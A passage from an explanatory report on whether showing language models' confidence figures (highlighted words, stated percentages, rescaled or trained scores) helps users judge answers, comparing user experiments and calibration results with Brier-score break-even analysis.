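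Token probabilities did help in a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, in which 120 people compared cars using a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw low-confidence measurements in red and high-confidence ones in green, a second saw only the low-confidence ones coloured, and a third saw no colours. All three groups did well on two easy pairs. On a hard pair, 58% of people with both colours and 53% of those with red only chose the right car, compared with 26% of those without colours.

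A car has only one correct length, so a low probability on that number is more likely to reflect uncertainty about a fact than a choice between synonyms. The researchers also made the cue accurate by giving the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the hard pair. The red figures therefore appeared where the mistakes were, and anyone who asked again got the right numbers.

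These were nearly ideal conditions for a confidence cue, with a warning in the right place and a quick check that worked. Even so, of the people who asked for a direct comparison of the hard pair and saw the colours, only about half asked a useful follow-up question. The group that saw the colours did only slightly better than chance at choosing between the two cars. The no-cue group did far worse, falling below chance because most people believed a wrong answer.

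### What caution costs

Making people more cautious can also lead them to reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked for this effect in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was equally likely to be right or wrong.

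One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a fixed disclaimer with instructions to verify the information, and a third saw the advice with low-probability words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
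|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

With highlighting, people resisted 62% of wrong advice instead of 44%, but followed only 52% of right advice instead of 66%. The second change was nearly as large as the first but wasn't statistically significant. In the bean-jar task, the share of people who fully adopted a helpful estimate fell significantly, from 47% to 30%. None of the three changes to the advice made final answers significantly more accurate on either task.

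People who saw highlighted advice also spent longer on it and rated it less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice. On the logic questions, their confidence in their own answer rose more when they had relied on the wrong party than when they had relied on the right one.

Bo and colleagues didn't report whether the highlights fell more often on wrong advice than on right advice. They may not have, because the researchers had GPT-4o produce advice for both right and wrong answers to the same question. A model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer it has been told to defend, and the word probabilities may not indicate that the answer is wrong.

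The disclaimer was the same for every answer, so it couldn't distinguish right advice from wrong. Yet on the logic questions, it was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice that people followed. However, the researchers didn't correct for the many comparisons they made, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the bean jars. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that people may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

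Whether highlighting helps depends on how often the advice is right. It increased reliance errors by 14 points when the advice was right and reduced them by 18 points when it was wrong, so it reduces total reliance errors only if fewer than about 56% (18/32) of the disputed answers are right. The threshold for improving final accuracy is probably lower, because people who reject wrong advice can still answer incorrectly, and participants had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly by themselves.

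Kim and colleagues also used an AI that was right half the time. Such experiments favour any cue that makes people more cautious, whether or not it is accurate. The models in the previous section's exam tests were right 79% of the time on average, and many current models do better. With advice that good, a cue that makes people equally wary of every answer could easily do more harm than good, unless checking is quick and people check answers instead of rejecting them.

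### The model's own number

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* is the experiment closest to ordinary chatbot use, because one of its groups saw the confidence figure the model stated, uncorrected. The 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups, answered eight medical questions like those in Kim and colleagues' study. All saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

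One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated when asked. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a percentage for each step, and a fourth saw individual words shaded by token probability.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
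| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of steps | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |

The word shading significantly increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. In signal detection terms, it shifted bias without improving sensitivity. Perhaps people were more reassured by the unshaded words, which looked certain, than worried by the shaded ones.

People who saw the diagram, by contrast, clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they searched the web less often. Their accuracy was about the same, and they weren't significantly faster. The diagram may have saved them needless checks, but they may have spent that time studying it. The three displays also differed in their graphics and in where their figures came from, so the results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

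The single percentage is the most relevant case. People who saw it were four points less accurate than people who saw none. They accepted fewer right answers and three points more wrong ones, though another set of figures in the paper puts that last increase at nine points. None of these differences was statistically significant. If all 384 answers in each group were independent, the 95% margin of error on the four-point difference would be about seven points, so the true effect could be anything from 11 points of harm to three points of benefit.

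The percentages that people saw don't fit very well with overconfidence, one of the paper's suggested explanations. The display showed 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% uncertainty for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the four right ones. Whatever it showed for the fourth right answer, the average stated confidence was between 45% and 58%, close to the model's 50% accuracy on these questions. The AUROC was at least 0.69. The cue was reasonably good, at least for these eight answers, but people still got no measurable benefit from it.

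One possible reason is that the display showed the model's uncertainty rather than its confidence, so a high number was a warning. Someone who glanced at "87%" might have thought the model was 87% sure. That would explain why acceptance moved in the wrong direction for both right and wrong answers, although chance could too. Some participants also said they didn't understand where the figure came from, or that it didn't match the quality of the answers.

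This experiment compared a model's own confidence figure with no figure, but the figure wasn't clearly overconfident. None of the experiments in this section compared answers shown with a clearly overconfident figure, such as the 98% that GPT-5.6-sol stated when it was right 83% of the time, with the same answers shown without one.

By the earlier arithmetic, inflated figures would mainly harm people who would otherwise have checked, and there may be many of them. Participants in the group without a display said they had searched the web themselves for about half of the questions.

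## How accurate a language model's cue must be

Published test results can show, without an experiment on people, whether a model's stated confidence would do more harm than good to a reader who takes it at face value. Under the break-even condition derived earlier, the cue gives a better Brier score than no cue if its miscalibration (the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy) is smaller than its discrimination (the variance in accuracy across confidence levels). This assumes the reader already knows how often the model is right overall.

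### Easy questions and hard ones

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both terms for Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The model answered 1,000 factual questions from each of four sets, ten times per question, and stated its confidence on a scale from 1 to 100.

| Questions | Right | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Better than no cue? |
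|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.052 | 0.059 | yes, narrowly |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.207 | 0.023 | no |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.297 | 0.040 | no |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.480 | 0.001 | no |

The cue is accurate enough only on the easiest set. On SimpleQA, where a warning would be most useful, stated confidence was off by 66 points on average and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

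A developer who tests a cue only on a mixture of easy and hard questions may approve one that makes things worse on the hard ones. If someone asks nine TriviaQA questions for every SimpleQA question, the cue's Brier score is about 0.219, slightly better than the 0.221 of a reader who assumes the overall accuracy of 67% every time. On the harder SimpleQA questions alone, the cue scores 0.53, while the reader who assumes 67% scores 0.42.

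Many papers report only average confidence and average accuracy, but that is enough to identify some failures. The miscalibration term is at least the square of the gap between the two averages, and the discrimination term can't exceed π(1 − π), where π is the accuracy. If the squared gap is larger than π(1 − π), the cue fails however well it ranks the answers. The detailed results from Michael and colleagues include failures of this kind in both directions:

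| Model and questions | Stated | Right | Squared gap | π(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, law school logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| o3, science trivia | 83% | 98% | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The second row shows that a confidence cue can fail the test even when the questions are easy. Someone who knows that o3 is nearly always right about science trivia does better to ignore its 83% confidence.

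Since π(1 − π) is never more than 0.25, any gap above 50 points is fatal. That rules out the small models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested on MMLU-Pro, with gaps of 60 to 78 points. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for unsolved mathematics problems fail too. Khaitan and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.351, while a flat forecast of 10% would have scored 0.093. (Nobody could have known that 10% in advance, though, and the forecasts would still have beaten a guess above about 61%.)

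Sánchez reports how many answers a frontier model gave in each confidence band on more ordinary work. When GPT-5.6-sol had to search through irrelevant documents, it marked 118 of its 123 answers at 90% or higher, and 81% of those were right. Only one of the other five was right. The miscalibration term is about 0.044, which exceeds the discrimination term of 0.016, so the cue fails. It also fails without the irrelevant documents, where miscalibration is 0.024 and discrimination is roughly zero, although differences within the top band could add a little discrimination.

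Other recent models state confidence much more accurately than a fixed figure would on easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions, and both models answered more than 90% correctly. Their stated confidence had Brier scores of 0.042 and 0.049, while a fixed figure equal to each model's accuracy would have scored 0.083 and 0.074.

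But when Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek in a separate step how likely the same answers were to be right, it gave 78% on average. The score rose to 0.132, which moved the cue from a clear pass to a clear fail.

### How stakes change the verdict

The break-even condition averages over all stakes, so whether a cue meets it does not determine whether the cue harms a particular user. Suppose a chatbot shows 88% confidence on every answer and is right 79% of the time, which are the averages for the eleven exam-tested models. A wrong answer costs the user €10.

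| Cost of a check | Accepts above | With the 88% figure | Knowing the true 79% | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 90% | checks | checks | none |
| €1.50 | 85% | accepts | checks | €0.60 |
| €2 | 80% | accepts | checks | €0.10 |
| €3 | 70% | accepts | accepts | none |

The same nine-point error is harmless in the first and last rows but expensive in the second. It does the most harm when the threshold is just below 88%, where it adds nearly €0.90 to the cost of each answer. No single calibration figure can therefore serve as a standard for every use.

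The confidence cue on GPT-5.6-sol's document answers would raise costs for a user with the traveller's original stakes, €50 for an error and €5 for a check. Without the cue, a user who knew that the model was right 79% of the time would check every answer, at €5 each. With it, they would accept the 118 confident answers, 22 of which were wrong, and the average cost would rise to about €9.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that gives high stakes more weight than the Brier score does. For a user who accepts answers only at confidence *t* or above, an accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and a declined answer earns nothing. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer with stated confidence *s* earns *s*, while a wrong one earns *s* + ln(1 − *s*), which is about −1.4 at 90% confidence and −3.6 at 99%.

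They don't include a no-cue baseline, but it is easy to calculate. A reader who knows only the accuracy π averages π + (1 − π) ln(1 − π). Here are three of their twelve models, tested on medical exam questions and on SimpleQA:

| Model | Medical, with cue | Medical, no cue | SimpleQA, with cue | SimpleQA, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.70 | −1.30 | 0.02 |
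| Phi-4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | −3.63 | 0.00 |

On the medical questions, the cue helps DeepSeek-R1's users slightly, makes no difference for GPT-4o's and hurts Phi-4's. The differences for DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 are only a little larger than the margins of error on their scores (0.03 and 0.07), but the SimpleQA results are clear. All twelve models scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users who followed the stated confidence figures would on average have done worse than users who never accepted an answer.

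GPT-4o's calibration error on the medical questions was only 3.5 points, but its cue did no better than break even on this score. Calibration that good isn't enough if the model gives a few wrong answers with near-certain confidence.

### Rescaling the figures

The simplest remedy is to rescale the stated confidence using past results, much as relabelling corrected the graded luggage cue. Isotonic regression, a common method, fits the new figures to past success rates without reversing the order of the original ones. Rescaling reduces only the miscalibration term, so a cue's value afterwards depends on how much discrimination it had before.

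Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several cues for a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model's own stated confidence had a calibration error of 7 points, with terms of 0.006 for miscalibration and 0.012 for discrimination. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity had a calibration error of 22 points, with terms of about 0.07 for miscalibration and 0.064 for discrimination.

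Without rescaling, the stated confidence passes and the classifier roughly breaks even. Perfect rescaling would reduce the first terms to zero and make the classifier five times as useful as the stated confidence. A developer who chose the cue with the lower calibration error would therefore choose the one that is less useful after rescaling.

On difficult questions, a model's confidence may carry too little information for rescaling to make it useful. Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut the calibration error of five models on SimpleQA from 61–89 points to 2–6. The models' results on the study's decision score rose from clearly negative to between 0.00 and 0.03. The rescaled confidence figures no longer did harm, but using them was hardly better than declining every answer.

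*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows a similar limit. After rescaling, one model, Jais, had confidence in two neighbouring bands for 98% of the Arabic questions. Jais was right 24% of the time in one band and 35% in the other. The terms are about 0.001 and 0.004, so the cue passes, but the reader learns very little from it.

### Training, and a change of subject

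A developer can also train the model to state better figures, for example by using the Brier score as a penalty. If an answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the expected penalty is lowest when the model states *p*. Unlike rescaling, training can improve both terms, because the model can learn to give different figures to answers it used to rate the same.

Xi and colleagues tested this method, called ConfTuner, on Qwen3-14B, along with one of their own. For theirs, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate the chance that an answer is right from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They then replaced the confidence figures in the model's sample answers with the probe's estimates and trained a new version of the model on the edited answers. They did all the rescaling and training on TriviaQA questions and used the other three question sets to test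 what happens when the subject matter shifts.

| Stated confidence | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: Brier score | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 points | 0.184 | 54 points | 0.468 |
| Rescaled | 1 point | 0.128 | 27 points | 0.236 |
| Trained on the Brier score | 5 points | 0.100 | 13 points | 0.136 |
| Trained on the probe's estimates | 1 point | 0.090 | 10 points | 0.141 |
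| No cue, accuracy known | – | about 0.19 | – | about 0.17 |

Rescaling works very well on the original questions but less well on new ones. On the other three sets, it halves the calibration error, but the cue still does worse than a reader who knows only how often the model is right on each set. Both kinds of training produce cues that do better than that reader on average. They also improve discrimination, raising the AUROC on the unfamiliar sets from 0.72 to 0.82 and 0.79.

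The averages again obscure poor results on the hardest set, SimpleQA. A closely related version of the probe method had a Brier score of about 0.11 there, worse than the roughly 0.07 for a reader who knows only how rarely the model is right. Training also had little effect on consistent misconceptions. When the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in every order of the options, its confidence stayed high, and so did the probe's estimate.

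Brier training did not always produce a coherent reply either. In about a fifth of ConfTuner's responses, the written reasoning also included a confidence figure. In 28% of those cases, it differed from the final figure by more than 20 points, giving a user who reads both two conflicting cues.

### Simpler questions, coarser labels and refusals

Some remedies need no training. Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4o ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. This cut the calibration error on expert-level chemistry from 49 points to 16, but raised it from 3 points to 6 on high school biology, which was already easy for the model. Users can't tell from a single figure for ten questions which of the ten to check, so the method improves calibration by giving up case-by-case discrimination.

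Wu and colleagues had models list three possible answers with a probability for each. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's decision score from −2.97 to −0.25. All five models they tested this way improved, but their scores stayed below zero.

Coarse labels such as "fairly sure" and "not sure" can't add discrimination either, but they may lose little of it. In the medical study, a Qwen model's rescaled confidence on English questions had a miscalibration term of 0.004 and a discrimination term of 0.040. Merging its seven confidence bands into two, split at 60%, lowers the discrimination term only to 0.032 and would leave users just two labels to learn. Answers in the lower band were right 39% of the time, and those in the upper band were right 75% of the time.

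The merged label mainly hurts people who need high accuracy. The top band held 12% of the questions, and the model answered 92% of those correctly. Someone who needs 90% accuracy could accept those answers if the label identified them, but the merged label hides them among answers that were right 69% of the time.

A model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. This works like a two-level confidence cue in which the user never sees the low-confidence answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on hard questions. In the last column, the model first had to consider its confidence, its ability and the effort required.

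| Model | Right, must answer | Right, may decline | Right, may decline after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 44% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52% | 53% | 53% |

The first two gained a lot, but even in the best result almost half of the remaining answers are wrong, and a user would see no warning on them. Gemini gained almost nothing because it seldom declined the questions it would have got wrong.

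A model that declines to answer also imposes one threshold on every user. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence did not fall as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. This is correct for a probability, since the chance of being right doesn't depend on the penalty, but someone else then has to account for the stakes, and the user usually knows them better than the developer does.

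### When equivalent prompts give different figures

A cue that passes a test with one prompt may fail with another. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), most benchmarks use a single prompt wording, so they can't reveal this problem.

Meyer and colleagues measured how much a language model's stated confidence depends on the wording of the question. They kept each answer fixed and asked the model for its confidence again in two equivalent ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the chance that the answer was wrong. The stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone.

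Many of those crossings would do little harm, since it hardly matters which side of the threshold an answer with a true rate of 79% falls on. But between 4% and 9% of the figures changed by at least 20 points, which is harder to dismiss.

Asking the model the question again was no safer. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight recurred in all three extra answers the researchers requested. There were too few errors to give precise rates for either model, but the results show that repeated answers can agree and still be wrong.

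Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence as a trigger for outside checking rather than as evidence that an answer is true. Users would check an answer when confidence is low, but wouldn't skip a check they would otherwise have made because confidence is high. A wrong cue could then lead to nothing worse than needless checks. The overconfident 88% in the stakes example would do no harm, since users wouldn't treat it as a reason to skip checking.

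A confidence cue used to trigger checking may rarely do so. If GPT-5.6-sol's users had checked every document answer marked below 90%, they would have checked five answers and found four mistakes. The other 22 mistakes were all in answers marked 90% or higher.

### Whether to show an unvalidated cue

The case for withholding an untested confidence figure is that its worst failures occur where neither the user nor the developer is likely to notice them. Qwen3-14B's confidence looked acceptable on trivia but was useless on harder facts. A user who sees only the figure can't tell which kind of question they have asked, and it most harms careful users who would otherwise have checked the answer.

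The counterargument is that even without a confidence figure, a chatbot's assured prose suggests that its answer is right. The break-even condition accounts for this, because a less accurate cue can still help a reader who starts out trusting the model too much. Qwen3-14B's very inaccurate confidence figures on SimpleQA would still improve the Brier score of a reader who otherwise assumed the model was right more than about 76% of the time. For GPT-5.6-sol's document answers, that threshold rises to about 96%.

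The argument that chatbots' assured prose makes readers too trusting is sound, but it justifies showing a bad cue only to very trusting readers. It also doesn't specifically support giving each answer its own percentage, because "This chatbot gets about eight in ten questions like this right" would correct the same excess of trust without indicating which answers are right. A developer needs far fewer checked answers to estimate that one figure than to validate every level of a cue.

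For a developer with no results, the trigger rule suggests a compromise of showing low confidence as a prompt to check and leaving out high confidence. A needless check costs the traveller €5, but skipping a needed one can cost up to €45. Users might take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, although in Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges on some answers made people more careful with the rest.

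A language model should show a full percentage only if, on questions like the ones users ask, its percentages get a better Brier score than a fixed figure equal to the model's accuracy. This should hold for the hard questions separately as well as overall. When the stakes are high, the developer also needs to know how often the model's most confident answers are right. Measuring a true rate of 95% to within two points takes about 450 checked answers at that confidence level, and a new model version, a new subject or a reworded prompt can mean repeating the check.
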